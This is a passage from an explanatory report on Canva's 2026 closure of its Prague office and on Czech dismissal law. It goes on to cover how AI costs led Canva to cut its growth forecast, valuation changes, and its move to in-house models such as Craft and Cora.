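A Czech employer can dismiss someone only for a reason listed in the Labour Code, such as organisational change, which covers closing a workplace or abolishing a job. *Výpověď z pracovního poměru*, a guide from the science faculty of Charles University in Prague, explains that notice must be in writing and that the notice period is at least two months. In the guide, the period starts on the first day of the following month, which was the rule until June 2025. The period now starts on the day the employee receives the notice. A developer who received notice on 6 November 2026 would therefore remain employed until 6 January 2027, instead of the end of January under the old rule.

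The employer must also pay severance when it dismisses someone for organisational reasons. The minimum is one month's average earnings for less than a year's service, two months' for one to two years, and three months' for two years or more. The table adds severance to the notice period and compares the total with Canva's six-month minimum, which included statutory pay.

| Length of service | Notice (months) | Severance (months) | Legal minimum (months) | Added by Canva (months) |
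|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 years | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 years or more | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The package that people on LinkedIn admired exceeded the legal minimum by much less in Prague than in Sydney. After four years' service, a Prague employee would get about four weeks' pay beyond the minimum, compared with 15 weeks' in Sydney. This assumes that Canva counted pay during the notice period towards the six months. If it paid the six months on top of notice pay, its longest-serving Czech staff would get three months' pay beyond the minimum.

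Sections 62 to 64 of the Czech Labour Code set further rules for collective dismissals, according to epravo.cz's *Hromadné propouštění zaměstnanců* (2023). Dismissals are collective if an employer dismisses enough people for organisational reasons within 30 days. The threshold is 10 people for an employer with 20 to 100 staff, 10% of the workforce for one with 101 to 300, and 30 people for a larger one. If at least five people are given notice, those who leave by agreement for the same reasons also count towards the threshold.

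The threshold of 10 dismissals applies to the legal employer, which in Prague may have been the old start-up, Smartmockups. A listing for Canva's *Engineering Manager (Frontend)* on the mockups team names Smartmockups as the company. An employer with about 50 staff that dismissed the great majority of them would have far exceeded the threshold.

In a collective dismissal, the employer must notify the union or works council in writing at least 30 days before giving employees notice, and then discuss ways to avoid or reduce the job losses. If staff have no representatives, it must inform each affected employee. It must also report its plans to the regional branch of the Labour Office, the state employment service.

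In February 2026, somebody used the Czech freedom of information law to ask the Prague branch of Úřad práce ČR about collective dismissals in one city district. The branch replied that employers had reported two plans there in three months (*Žádost o poskytnutí informací*, 2026). A similar request about the district around Na Příkopě might settle whether and when Canva filed a report.

### How staff could leave within days

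Employees can have a few days to leave the office and still have two months' notice, because an employer can tell them to stop working at once and keep paying them until the notice period ends. Under Czech law, an employer that gives its staff no work during that time generally owes them their full average earnings. They remain employees throughout the notice period, even after they have handed back their passes and lost their accounts.

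Lupa's "few days" may refer to Canva's worldwide deadline for closing departing employees' work accounts, which was the end of the week of the announcement.

The other route is a written agreement between employer and employee to end the job on any date they both accept. The employee still gets statutory severance if the reason is organisational, but loses pay for the unused notice period unless the agreement makes up for it. An employee offered six months' salary might well sign. Employees can also refuse, in which case the employer has to give ordinary notice.

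The 30-day rule is harder to reconcile with Lupa's account. If Canva first told its Prague staff on 4 November and handed out notices that week, the notices came about a month too early for a collective dismissal. Canva could have informed staff privately in October, or asked them to sign agreements. Sedlák may also have used "notice" to mean the news that notice was coming. No public evidence shows that Canva broke the law, but the dates on the notices would matter to anyone challenging a dismissal.

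A dispute of this kind did arise at SUSE, a German company that develops the Linux operating system and has one of its two most important branches in the Czech Republic. Its Czech union said SUSE had not met all the Labour Code's requirements, particularly those on consultation, when it cut jobs (Sedlák, *V Česku propouští další velká softwarová společnost*).

### A bad year for Czech software jobs

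The people leaving Canva were looking for work at the same time as staff from several other software companies. Productboard, a Czech maker of product-planning software, had dismissed more than 30% of its employees in April 2026 as it moved to what its founder, Hubert Palán, called an "AI-only" organisation, according to Lupa.cz's *ProductBoard*. Mews, which makes software for hotels, later announced that it would cut about 15% of its 1,350 staff, or roughly 200 people. Brejlová reported in *Jednorožec Mews propouští* that Mews's founder, Richard Valtr, said the world was changing with AI and the company had to change too.

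The closest parallel to Canva is Pipedrive, an Estonian company that makes software for sales teams. In late October its chief executive, Paulo Cunha, told staff that the company would have fewer teams, management layers and locations, and would work more like the start-up it once was, according to Daily Baltic's *Pipedrive plans sweeping cuts and fewer offices* (2026). Perkins made much the same argument to Canva's staff a week later. Pipedrive then said it would close its offices in Prague, with about 40 people, and Lisbon, with 220. It was also cutting 236 of its 380 jobs in Estonia. Cunha explained in Daily Baltic's *Pipedrive to lay off 236 employees in Estonia* (2026) that most of the core teams should work from the same offices.

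Pipedrive's Czech staff formed a union in record time, according to Lupa coverage linked in Sedlák's report on Canva. Mews employees had done the same at the end of October. Sedlák reported in *Zaměstnanci českého jednorožce založili odbory* that they wanted a binding collective agreement and a chance to comment on layoffs before management decided on them. Their union belongs to ICT Union, which by then had branches in nine technology companies in the Czech Republic, including Microsoft and Red Hat but not Canva. Vlková (2026), in *Chcete lepší důkaz paniky mezi ajťáky kvůli AI?*, described well-paid programmers turning to unions because they no longer considered their profession safe.

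A union would have given about 50 people a single body to receive and question the plans. It would not necessarily have saved the Prague centre, since Czech law requires an employer to consult over collective dismissals but not to reach agreement.

FTMO, a Prague trading business, wanted to hire hundreds of people and credited AI for its expansion, according to Lupa. But large employers were also cutting jobs. In December, Matějková (2026) reported in *Propouštění ve velkých technologických korporacích dopadá i na české „ajťáky“* that SAP, the German business software group, planned to dismiss at least 10,000 people worldwide, about 9% of its workforce.

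### AI or distance from Sydney

Sedlák's headline describes Canva as one of the victims of the AI market. The article gives three reasons: software companies are under pressure from AI, Perkins wanted Canva to become flexible again, and the company needed capital because it was investing in AI tools. Perkins's note did not name AI, so the emphasis on it is partly Sedlák's.

The need for capital does little to explain why Canva picked Prague. If 50 people cost $100,000 each a year (an invented figure), closing the centre would save $5 million annually, well under 1% of Canva's revenue. All the redundancies together would save much more, but Canva could have saved $5 million at almost any office.

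AI might have made the Prague team's product less valuable, though Canva has not given this as a reason. A user can now ask an image generator for a picture of a mug with a logo on it, which is close to what Smartmockups sold. But Canva's August advertisement suggests that it still wanted to build 3D tools. It also said that the new engineer would work with Canva's AI teams, so Canva did not see 3D design and AI simply as rivals.

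Location explains who lost their jobs better than AI does. The Czech team listed on StartupJobs included engineers, designers, a software tester, a content lead and a human resources partner. An employer cutting jobs that AI could do would be unlikely to pick nearly everyone in one city, whatever their work, but one gathering its product teams in Sydney could easily do so. The Prague office was far from Sydney and small enough to close without disrupting much of the company.

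Other Czech cases show why companies' remarks about AI need to be checked individually. SUSE blamed AI and automation for its cuts, but Lupa reported that they might be connected with a planned sale of the company, which its owner needed to make attractive to buyers. The link with AI was much more direct at JetBrains, a Prague-based maker of tools for programmers. Programmers who let AI write their code have less need for a traditional code editor, and the company made its first loss in 2025. Sedlák's *Ruský softwarový fenomén s centrálou v Praze propouští kvůli AI* reports that JetBrains offered staff about half a year's pay to leave voluntarily, and up to a year's pay to those with long service. The article also places Canva in a wave of layoffs caused by AI, but there is much less evidence about Canva's Prague office.

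AI may still have played a part in Prague, either by slowing Canva's growth or because executives thought a smaller team in Sydney could do the work with AI. A comparison with Kaleido AI would be useful, because Canva bought it in the same year as Smartmockups and it is based in Vienna, in the same time zone as Prague. If Canva kept its AI developers in Vienna while dismissing the mockup team, distance alone cannot have been the reason. If it moved or closed both teams, Lupa's headline would be less convincing.

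## How AI costs led Canva to lower its growth forecast

In the first week of August 2026, three months before it ended development in Prague, Canva told investors to expect revenue growth of 20% that year instead of 30%. The lower forecast stemmed from a set of AI features released in April, which people used far more than Canva had planned for.

### The launch of Canva AI 2.0

Canva launched Canva AI 2.0 on 16 April. Perkins called it the company's "biggest launch ever", according to BusinessWorld's *Canva AI 2.0 brings agentic, automation features to power end-to-end design process*. Gordon (2026) explained in *Canva admits it 'jumped the gun' on AI* that users could describe what they wanted by typing or speaking, and that more than a dozen specialised AI agents shared the work of making it. Clune reported for Capital Brief that the software could also draw on a user's material in Slack,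 Zoom, Google Drive and other services.

Dividing the work among agents can make a single request expensive. Suppose a baker asks for a poster and three social media posts to advertise a new cake. One agent might plan the campaign, another write the words and a third make four pictures, each of which needs a separate run of an image model. A fourth agent might check the layout, bringing the total to seven model runs for one request. Companies that supply models generally charge for the amount of text a model processes or the number of images it makes, so Canva would pay for every run. Canva has not published how many runs a typical request needed.

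In April, Canva's executives argued that building AI in-house let the company deliver features faster and more cheaply than rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But according to Dong (董), in *AI应用公司毛利故事遭遇首次"体检"* ("AI app companies' profit-margin story gets its first check-up"), which summarises reporting by The Information, Canva's own image and video models were not ready in time for the rollout. Canva therefore had to keep using more expensive third-party models just as demand was about to jump.

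SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Canva first offered the new features as a "research preview" to the first million users who found them on its home page, and planned a wider release within weeks. That was less than 0.4% of Canva's monthly users. Starting with a small group lets a company find faults and measure costs before everyone else gets access.

### From a surge in use to a pause

Kaye (2026) reported in the Reuters article *Australia’s Canva unveils ‘anti-slop’ AI model, eyes return to growth and IPO* that use of Canva's AI tripled almost overnight. In August, Perkins told Osmonbekov that people using Canva AI 2.0 were creating three times as many designs as users of the previous version, which may be the same increase. BusinessWorld reported a separate tripling in the year before the launch, so Canva already knew that demand for its AI was rising fast. Perkins said that demand for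 the new features still "significantly exceeded" what the company expected.

Canva has not disclosed what it paid for third-party models. Obrecht gave Kaye a hypothetical example in which each of Canva's roughly 250 million monthly users consumed a dollar's worth of AI a month. That would cost the company $250 million a month, most of which would go to outside suppliers. Canva's revenue averaged about $307 million a month in the second quarter of 2026, so the AI bill in this example would equal about four-fifths of revenue.

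Some of the cost problem may have been a forecast based on early users. Very few people had the new features at first, and Canva has not said how many had them by the time it stopped adding users. Obrecht's explanation to Kaye is consistent with this: "If we scaled this out to everyone, it would honestly hurt the business." But Kaye also wrote of a "cost blowout" and "runaway costs", which suggests that the bills had already risen sharply.

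Kaye reported that Canva paused the rollout, while Perkins said the company had slowed it to rebuild the underlying technology and reduce the cost of each task before offering the features widely. Neither said when the change was made. The wider release was due within weeks of 16 April and investors heard about the delay in early August, so Canva must have changed its plan between those dates.

Canva gave investors the lower forecast along with disappointing results. *Canva's backers cut $7.1bn as the AI bill comes due* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's second-quarter revenue was below its internal target.

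The new forecast was gloomier than it sounds. Revenue grew by 25.2% in the second quarter, and if it grew at about the same rate in the first, Canva was well ahead of 20% at the halfway point. To finish the year at 20%, its growth would have to fall to around 16% in the second half. (This assumes that the second half of 2025 brought in about 54% of that year's revenue, which is plausible for a company growing at Canva's pace.)

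### Why a pause lowers revenue

Canva lowered its revenue forecast because its response to higher AI bills meant that fewer people would see its AI features. It had expected the rollout of those features to bring in paying subscribers, according to The Information's *Figma, Canva Showing Growing Pains of AI Pivot*.

On a freemium service, free users typically try a feature, come to rely on it, and pay for more when they reach the limit of their free allowance. Users who don't get the feature can't reach that limit, so they don't have this reason to pay.

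Timing makes the effect larger, because subscribers pay every month. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Canva expected its new AI features to attract 500,000 extra subscribers at the start of each month from June to December, each paying $10 a month. Those who joined in June would make seven payments by the end of the year, those who joined in July six, and so on, for a total of $140 million. If Canva delayed the features by six months, only the December group would join in 2026, and they would pay $5 million. The delay would reduce the year's revenue by $135 million, even if no existing customer left and all the missing subscribers joined later.

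A six-month delay is a reasonable assumption, since Obrecht told Kaye that the problems with Canva AI 2.0 had set the company's growth back by about that long. The assumed number of subscribers is probably too high, because it adds up to 3.5 million extra subscribers in seven months, and Canva gained about four million paying subscribers in all of 2025.

Even so, $135 million is less than half of what Canva cut from its forecast. Ten percentage points of growth were worth roughly $300 million, given 2025 revenue of a little over $3 billion. Some of the rest could have come from existing subscribers moving to more expensive plans.

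Canva's ordinary business was probably also weaker than expected. Subscribers who joined because of a wider release in May would have made only one or two payments by the end of June, so the delay can explain little of the second-quarter shortfall. The Information's *Canva Hits AI Speedbump on Costs, ChatGPT Competition* reported, citing one unnamed person, that more of Canva's users had turned to ChatGPT after OpenAI improved its image generation in April. Kaye wrote in December that quality problems had led some customers to choose rival products.

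The pause could lower revenue but raise profit in the short term if the extra subscribers would have paid Canva less than it spent on AI for users who stayed on the free plan. Hernandez, the PitchBook analyst, told Osmonbekov he was sure Canva was trying to protect its profitability before a stock market listing. Canva has not published a profit forecast, so outsiders cannot check how much the pause saved.

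### Heavy use and few new subscribers

In August, Perkins told Osmonbekov that the response to Canva AI 2.0 "validated the demand" but showed that Canva had to make each task cheaper.

By December, Obrecht was giving a less flattering account. He agreed that free users had cost far more than expected, and told Gordon that Canva had not understood "the magnitude of how much people would use the product". He said the company had tried to fit AI into a freemium business with one of the world's largest groups of free users, and "it just didn't fit". According to Dong, Obrecht had already told colleagues that cutting AI costs had become much more important.

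But Obrecht also said that the product wasn't good enough. If it had been "amazing" and people had used it "like crazy", he told Gordon, Canva would probably have accepted the extra costs. The company was not seeing the usage or the "core funnel metrics" it needed. Funnel metrics measure how many people drop out at each step between visiting and becoming a paying customer.

Obrecht complained of both too much use and too little, but he was probably referring to different kinds of use. A free user who asks for the same poster eight times because the first seven are poor adds a lot to Canva's AI bill and has little reason to subscribe. A small business that makes its posters with Canva every week may add as much, but is much more likely to pay for a subscription. Canva has not published figures showing how common each pattern was.

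The two executives also had different reasons for what they said. Perkins was talking to *Fortune* days after disappointing investors, and high demand is a reassuring explanation for a missed target. Obrecht was launching Cora, the replacement for Canva AI 2.0, so he had reason to criticize the old product. His explanation is still more convincing. People readily try free products, so heavy use by free users is weak evidence that they would pay. Poor quality also explains why Canva could not charge more to cover its costs.

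### How the costs and subscriptions add up

An example with invented numbers shows why Canva needed both cheaper AI and more subscribers. If 20 million free users each made 20 AI requests a month, and each request cost Canva 2 cents, the 400 million requests would cost it $8 million a month.

If every user makes three times as many requests, the bill rises to $24 million. If Canva then cuts the cost of a request by 90%, to a fifth of a cent, the bill falls to $2.4 million. This is only 70% less than the original bill because the extra use offsets part of the saving. Perkins described a similar situation in August, when she told Osmonbekov that the cost of a task had fallen by nearly 90% while users were making three times as many designs.

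If 1% of these 20 million people, for example, start paying $10 a month because they like the AI features, they bring in $2 million a month. The table shows what the new subscribers pay minus the AI bill, in millions of dollars a month. It assumes that these subscribers use AI as much as they did before subscribing.

| Situation | AI bill | 1% start paying | 5% start paying | 12% start paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
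| Original use, 2 cents a request | 8 | −6 | +2 | +16 |
| Triple use, 2 cents a request | 24 | −22 | −14 | 0 |
| Triple use, 0.2 cents a request | 2.4 | −0.4 | +7.6 | +21.6 |

With 5% of users paying, Canva makes $2 million a month at the original level of use. If use triples and the paying share stays the same, it loses $14 million a month. Obrecht described this combination of heavy use and too few new customers. If the paying share also triples, to 15%, subscriptions bring in $30 million and Canva makes $6 million. It could then afford the higher bill, which Obrecht said he would have accepted for a better product.

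At triple the use, and before the 90% cut in cost, 12% of these free users would have to subscribe for Canva to break even. About the same share of all Canva's users paid for anything at the end of 2025, after more than twelve years in business, and a single set of features was unlikely to win over as many again. After the cut, only 1.2% would have to subscribe.

The table leaves out how long people take to decide to subscribe. Suppose 1% of the original 20 million subscribe each month and all of them stay. Their combined monthly payments would grow by $2 million each month and match the $24 million monthly AI bill in the twelfth month. By then, Canva would have spent $288 million on AI and received $156 million from the new subscribers, a shortfall of $132 million. At the lower AI cost of $2.4 million a month, their payments would exceed the bill in the second month.

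The number of requests in this example is plausible. Sacra puts use of Canva's AI tools at 800 million a month, twice the original 400 million. The price of 2 cents is much more doubtful, because some requests need only a few words from a small model and others need a video. At that price and the tripled use, each free user costs Canva $1.20 a month, close to the one dollar in Obrecht's example.

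### Figma's free test products

Figma, which sells design software mainly to professional teams, published its second-quarter results on 5 August, the same week that Canva's new forecast became public. It too was paying for AI that brought in no money. Some of its newest features, including an AI agent for design work, were still in beta, available to customers while Figma tested and improved them. Praveer Melwani, the chief financial officer, said in Figma's *Prepared Remarks* (2026) that the company did not charge for beta products and that "we bear the cost of inference".

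AI had already made Figma's business less profitable. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its service, fell from about 92% to 86% during 2025, which Fortune (2026) attributed to the cost of inference. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and equipment purchases, fell from 24% of revenue in the second quarter of 2025 to 14% a year later. Melwani said inference was the largest single reason for this drop, though the company's annual conference also added to costs.

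Hernandez told Osmonbekov that Canva and Figma had "hit the same wall". The comparison holds for AI costs, but the two companies were in quite different positions. Figma's revenue grew by 48% in the second quarter. In March it had begun to limit the AI use included in each subscription and to sell extra credits. Its gross margin then rose by two and a half percentage points in one quarter, to 85%. Figma raised its annual revenue forecast by $40 million in the same week that investors learned Canva had lowered its growth forecast.

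Investors were still unhappy, because Figma expected growth to slow to 36% in the third quarter. Dong reported that its shares fell by about 15% in a day. On a call recorded in S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Figma, Inc. FQ2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Melwani told analysts that the forecast was cautious because Figma does not count on income from a new AI product until it has seen customers pay. Figma first offers the product for free, which lowers the company's gross margin, and starts charging once the product is better and cheaper to run.

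Figma's approach is easier for a company whose users mostly work for businesses that already pay it. More than 80% of Figma's customers spending over $10,000 a year were using AI credits every week, so it could start charging people who had a budget and needed AI for their work. Most of Canva's users pay nothing. Canva can limit their free AI use, but many would probably stop using it rather than subscribe.

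### Why valuations of Canva range from $27.5 billion to $42 billion

The lower forecast also changed what investors thought Canva was worth. Canva has no daily share price, and four valuations made within about sixteen months differ by as much as $14.5 billion.

| Date | Valuation | Whose figure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $42 billion | Buyers in the employee share sale | Price they paid for shares |
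| August 2026 | $34.9 billion | Blackbird and Airtree | Investors' estimate after outside assessments |
| August 2026 | About $31 billion | Canva | Independent valuation used to price employees' shares |
| By December 2026 | $27.5 billion | MSCI | Quotes from brokers |

Only the $42 billion valuation is based on a known sale of shares at that price. The investment manager Fidelity took part, according to Sacra, and the price was more than 30% above Canva's October 2024 valuation of $32 billion. The sale is good evidence of what some investors would pay in August 2025. By August 2026 that evidence was a year old, and it predated Canva AI 2.0, the lower forecast and much of the fall in other software companies' shares.

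Blackbird and Airtree are Australian venture capital firms that have backed Canva for many years and have to tell their own investors what their holdings are worth. On 14 August, the Australian Financial Review reported that they had cut their valuation of Canva by 17%, to $34.9 billion. They did so after commissioning independent assessments, according to State of AI's *AI Cost Canva $7 Billion and Its 2026 Listing* (2026).

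Canva's own valuation fell further. Dina reported that this valuation, which sets the price at which employees can sell their shares, fell 20% in a year, from $38.9 billion to $31 billion. Shilovsky (2026), in *Question marks over valuation as Canva makes AI pivot*, gave the earlier figure as $40 billion, which may be rounded or refer to a different date. Both earlier figures were below $42 billion before the trouble with AI costs, so part of the gap between the company's valuation and its backers' must come from how they calculate it.

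The type of share may be one reason. Venture capital firms usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold cheaply. Employees usually hold ordinary shares, which valuers often mark down because they lack that protection. Canva has not publicly explained its method, so this is only a likely explanation.

MSCI, a company that compiles stock market indexes, arrived at $27.5 billion from brokers' quotes, as Gordon reported in December. These brokers arrange sales of existing shares in private companies, known as the secondary market. A quote is only a price at which somebody might trade, and it may apply to a small number of shares. Buyers will also want a lower price because the shares could be hard to resell. MSCI warns in a brochure that sales in this market can be slow, complex and "subject to discounts". Its figure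 is also the latest of the four, and could reflect bad news that came after August.

Gary Tian, a finance professor at Macquarie University, told Shilovsky that slower growth and higher costs make a premium valuation "harder to defend". Investors in a fast-growing company are mostly paying for revenue it has yet to earn. After five years, revenue growing at 30% a year reaches 3.7 times its original level, while revenue growing at 20% a year reaches about 2.5 times, a third less. If each customer also costs more to serve, less of that revenue becomes profit.

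The fall in Canva's valuation relative to its revenue shows how much investors' expectations had changed. In August 2025, buyers valued the company at about 14 times its annualized second-quarter revenue. On the same basis, Blackbird and Airtree valued it at about nine and a half times revenue in August 2026, and MSCI at seven and a half. Everyone who valued the company thought it was worth less than a year earlier, although its sales had grown by a quarter.

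State of AI went too far in blaming AI costs for the whole $7.1 billion that Blackbird and Airtree cut from their valuation of Canva. Investors had been marking down software companies for months, including some with no free users to support. A valuer who looked at Adobe's and Figma's share prices would probably have lowered Canva's valuation even without the new forecast. The forecast made a cut much harder to avoid, but no published figure separates its effect from that of the wider fall in software valuations.

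Canva's valuation has also recovered from a bigger cut. In July 2022, Blackbird and another backer, Square Peg, reduced their valuations of the company by 36%, from $40 billion to $25.6 billion, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Canva downgrade sparks valuation rethink for local tech* (2022). Three years later, buyers paid a price that valued it at $42 billion. Canva had grown quickly in between, but the new forecast cast doubt on whether that growth would continue.

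Startup Daily reported that Blackbird had told its investors Canva would be ready to list in the second half of 2026. By December, Obrecht would not give Kaye a target date for listing. He said Canva had to get its growth back up first, because without growth there would not be enough buyers for its shares.

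## Canva's move to its own AI models

Obrecht expected that growth to come from Cora, the AI agent Canva launched on 8 December 2026 to replace Canva AI 2.0. He told Kaye that Cora was "the spark we've been looking for". Cora runs largely on models Canva built itself.

### Why build a model instead of renting one

Canva AI 2.0 had depended on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which companies such as OpenAI and Google charge for by the request. In August, Perkins said that the average AI task had cost too much and that Canva had relied too heavily on these models, according to Song's article *캔바, 디자인용 자체 이미지 모델 ‘크래프트’…구도·글자를 먼저 설계한 뒤 그린다* ("Canva's own image model for design, 'Craft', plans composition and text before it draws") (송, 2026).

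A frontier model needs an enormous number of parameters, the values a model adjusts as it learns, to handle tasks as different as explaining tax law, fixing computer code and translating Korean. Even a request to move a headline uses a large share of them. A company that mostly needs design edits can train a much smaller model on designs. If both models use all their parameters for each request, one with 20 billion does about a twentieth of the arithmetic of one with 400 billion, and it usually answers sooner. The company also stops paying the supplier's profit margin.

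Canva has to pay for its own model before anyone uses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outside supplier charges 4 cents an image, and Canva could make the same image for 0.4 cents if it spent $50 million a year on researchers, training and spare chips. Canva would break even at about 1.4 billion images a year, or 116 million a month. A start-up with the same costs whose customers made a million images a month would save only $432,000 a year, far less than the $50 million it spent.

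Canva's users were already running its AI tools about 800 million times a month, though not always to make images. That volume is consistent with Obrecht's statement to Kaye that only Canva's scale had allowed it to stop relying solely on outside suppliers.

Owning the models has other drawbacks. Canva has to pay for each improvement itself, whereas OpenAI's customers get a better model whenever OpenAI releases one. Canva also needs enough chips for its busiest hours, and some of them will sit idle overnight. Obrecht had accepted this by April, when he told Gordon that with so many users "we have to own our models" and the infrastructure they run on. He added that Canva was exploring whether users' own devices could do some of the computing, which Canva would then not have to pay for.

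### Leonardo.Ai and the models Canva had in April

Much of Canva's expertise came from Leonardo.Ai. The startup had 19 million registered users and a team of 120 when Canva bought it in 2024 for an undisclosed price, according to MarTech's *Canva acquires genAI startup Leonardo.AI*. Two months later, Canva launched Dream Lab, a tool that makes pictures from written descriptions. It ran on Leonardo's Phoenix model, according to Capital Brief's *Leonardo.Ai begins a second life under Canva*. Leonardo's staff also formed the core of a new research division, Canva Original Research and Exploration, which had more than 120 people by April 2026.

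In October 2025 Canva introduced the Canva Design Model, which produces a page of separate text, photographs and shapes that the user can rearrange. Phoenix and its successor at Leonardo, Lucid Origin, each produce a single picture. Danny Wu, Canva's head of AI products, said the Design Model was much smaller than the leading language models, according to The Letter Two's *Canva’s New Design Model and AI Assistant* (2025). Canva did not disclose the model's size or any benchmark results, so outsiders had little way to judge it.

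Canva promoted three more specialised models when it launched Canva AI 2.0 in April. The table gives Canva's claims, as Capital Brief reported them, about how each model compares with what Canva called comparable frontier alternatives.

| Model | What it does | Claimed speed | Claimed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteus | Applies a visual style to a picture | 2 times faster | 23 times cheaper |
| Lucid Origin | Makes pictures | 5 times faster | 30 times cheaper |
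| I2V | Turns a picture into video | 7 times faster | 17 times cheaper |

Canva's headline claim was that its models were up to seven times faster and 30 times cheaper, but none of the three models achieved both.

The table also appears to conflict with Dong's report that Canva's image and video models were not ready for the April launch. Dong may have meant a newer generation, since Canva did not release its next image model until October. Canva's existing models also covered only part of the work. Canva AI 2.0 had to understand a brief, write the text and plan several designs at once, and Canva probably still needed outside language models for much of that.

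Canva has not publicly explained the delay. Its first generation of models took more than two years to develop, according to Capital Brief. In April, Canva said it could now train, evaluate and release a model in as little as a month, but that is more plausible for an update than for a new kind of model. The launch also coincided with Canva Create, the company's flagship event, in Los Angeles. The date of such an event is hard to move, and Obrecht admitted to Gordon in December that Canva had "probably jumped the gun a bit early".

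### Craft, the first model Canva built from scratch

Canva released an image model called Craft on 22 October, ten weeks after the lower growth forecast became public. *Canva launches Craft* (Hale, 2026) describes it as the company's first publicly available image generation model. That is right only if Leonardo's models don't count, because Canva's users had been making pictures with one of them, Phoenix, for two years. Song more accurately describes Craft as the first image model Canva designed and trained from scratch.

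Craft works in two stages. A planning model turns the request into a plan that sets what the picture should contain, how large each element should be and where any text should go. A second model then draws the picture from that plan. This helps with images such as advertisements, which need the product in the right place, a readable headline and room for a line telling people what to do next. A model that goes straight from the request to the pixels can easily run out of space for that line.

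Canva trained Craft on millions of human-made templates from its own library, rather than mainly on photographs. The templates included posters, menus, presentations and other text-heavy designs. A model can learn spacing and alignment from these designs, which is hard to do from photographs. Canva then fine-tuned Craft on selected examples and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better results, with feedback from professional designers. Canva says Craft can write text in 55 languages.

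Canva ran the first set of tests itself. Designers and researchers compared more than 25,000 pairs of images, each with one image from Craft and one from a leading rival. Song reports the number of comparisons but not how often Craft won, so they are better evidence of how much testing Canva did than of Craft's quality.

The published rankings come from DesignArena, a website that rates models using the public's judgments. Canva reported that Craft entered in fourth place among image models. It ranked first of 87 models for people and portraits, first of 85 for landscapes and nature, second for abstract images and patterns, and fourth for products. Canva also said its research division had become the second-ranked image generation lab in the world, which is consistent with Craft's fourth place if one company owns all three models above it.

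These are good results for a new model, but they don't test what Canva built Craft to do. JJ Fiasson, Leonardo's founder and now Canva's head of generative AI, recommended Craft for work where the layout and text have to be perfect. Portraits and landscapes usually contain no headline or price, so a ranking for posters or menus would be better evidence of how well Craft does that work.

### One agent in place of more than a dozen

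Canva AI 2.0 used more than a dozen specialised agents, including ones for video, documents and presentations. Canva's April announcement, reproduced in Agile Brand Guide's *Canva Unveils Canva AI 2.0, Reimagining How The World Designs and Works*, described an "orchestration layer" that chose and coordinated the tools. Cora, by contrast, is a single agent. According to Dotson (2026), in *Canva unveils Cora, rebuilding its agentic AI platform from the ground up*, Canva made the functions of its whole platform available to Cora as tools. Cora also works directly in the Canva Design Format, the company's own way of storing designs.

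Replacing a group of agents with one can save money. When one agent hands work to another, the second has to process the brief and the half-finished design before it can start, and Canva pays for that processing each time. Information can also be lost in the handoff, so one agent might write a poster in a cheerful tone while another writes the email in a formal one. A single agent has the context for the whole job, but it has to be competent at every part of it.

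Cora built on earlier work more than Canva suggested. Capital Brief reported in April that Canva had already spent two years adapting every feature so that an AI agent could operate it. Cora uses the same approach, and Canva could hardly have built it in eight months without those two years of work.

In *Canva estrena Cora, una IA que diseña por ti* ("Canva launches Cora, an AI that designs for you"), Medina (2026) illustrates how Cora works with the example of a taco restaurant owner in Mexico City who asks for a flyer for Tuesday's tacos al pastor at 15 pesos, then five Instagram posts in the same style.

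As the owner types, Cora shows templates made by human designers, and the selection changes with each word. The owner can pick one and choose how powerful a version of Cora to use. Canva has not published the exact steps that follow, but they are probably something like this. Cora reads the template as a collection of objects and edits them with Canva's tools, putting in the restaurant's name and the new price. It finds a photograph of tacos or has an image model make one. For the Instagram posts, it keeps the fonts and colours and rearranges the objects to fit a different shape. The owner can close the laptop while Cora works. If tacos later go up to 18 pesos, the owner clicks on the price and types the new number.

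### Why an editable design is harder to make

A flat picture of the same flyer would be much easier to produce. A square picture 1,080 pixels wide is a grid of about 1.2 million coloured dots, and an image model only has to make them look right together.

A flyer can look perfect and still break when someone first edits it. To be editable, the price has to be real text, in a font the software recognises, with room for a longer number. The photograph has to be a separate object, with a background behind it that will show if someone moves it. The file also has to record which objects lie on top of which.

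Layered designs are also harder to find. The web holds billions of flat pictures, but most designers publish only the finished image and keep the working file. Canva stores the working files, and Dotson reports that Canva trained Cora on billions of design and editing actions. The big AI labs would struggle to collect a record of what people changed and in what order.

Editable designs also save Canva computing power. Liz Miller, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Canva revamps its platform with Canva AI 2.0*, said that someone who asks a chatbot to change one element of a flat image gets a whole new image. Each attempt runs the model again, while correcting a price by hand in an editable design needs no AI.

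Canva's Magic Layers feature, which users can apply to images made with Craft, splits a flat picture into separate objects. The software then has to invent whatever was hidden behind each one. Both this feature and editable output predate December. Canva introduced Magic Layers in March, and in its April announcement it promised that when a user asked for a change, "only that changes".

### What Canva still sends to outside models

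Obrecht told Kaye that Canva would still use frontier labs for the hardest tasks, but Canva has not said which ones. *Canva推出AI助手Cora 成本骤降90%应对增长放缓* (2026) ("Canva launches AI assistant Cora, cutting costs 90% to counter slowing growth"), a brief item on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports that Canva's own models handle image generation, design editing and understanding editable designs. Faisal (2026), in *Canva Launches Cora, an 'Anti-Slop' AI Agent*, reports that Cora can also search the web, write strategy documents and run code. These jobs depend more on general knowledge and reasoning, so they are the most likely to go to outside models.

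Even if Canva sends only a small share of tasks to outside suppliers, they can make up much of its AI bill. Suppose, using invented prices, that every task once cost Canva 4 cents at an outside supplier, and its own models now do the same work for 0.2 cents, a saving of 95%. If 5% of tasks still go outside at the old price, the average cost is 0.39 cents, about 90% less than before, and those tasks make up about half the bill. If 15% go outside, the average is 0.77 cents and the saving falls to 81%.

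Kaye wrote that Cora "largely eliminates" what Canva pays outside suppliers. That would be true only if Canva's own models handled nearly all requests, including most of the expensive ones. Canva would also spend some of the savings on chips and electricity.

### Testing the cost and speed claims

Canva and its executives have made several claims about the saving from using Canva's own AI models. The claims do not all compare the same things, but news reports have tended to treat them as one. International Business Times' *Canva's AI Gamble Backfired, Hitting Over 1,200 Jobs And Hitting Its Valuation* (2026), for example, gives the saving as 90% in its headline and "up to 95%" in its text.

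| When | Claim | Compared with | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
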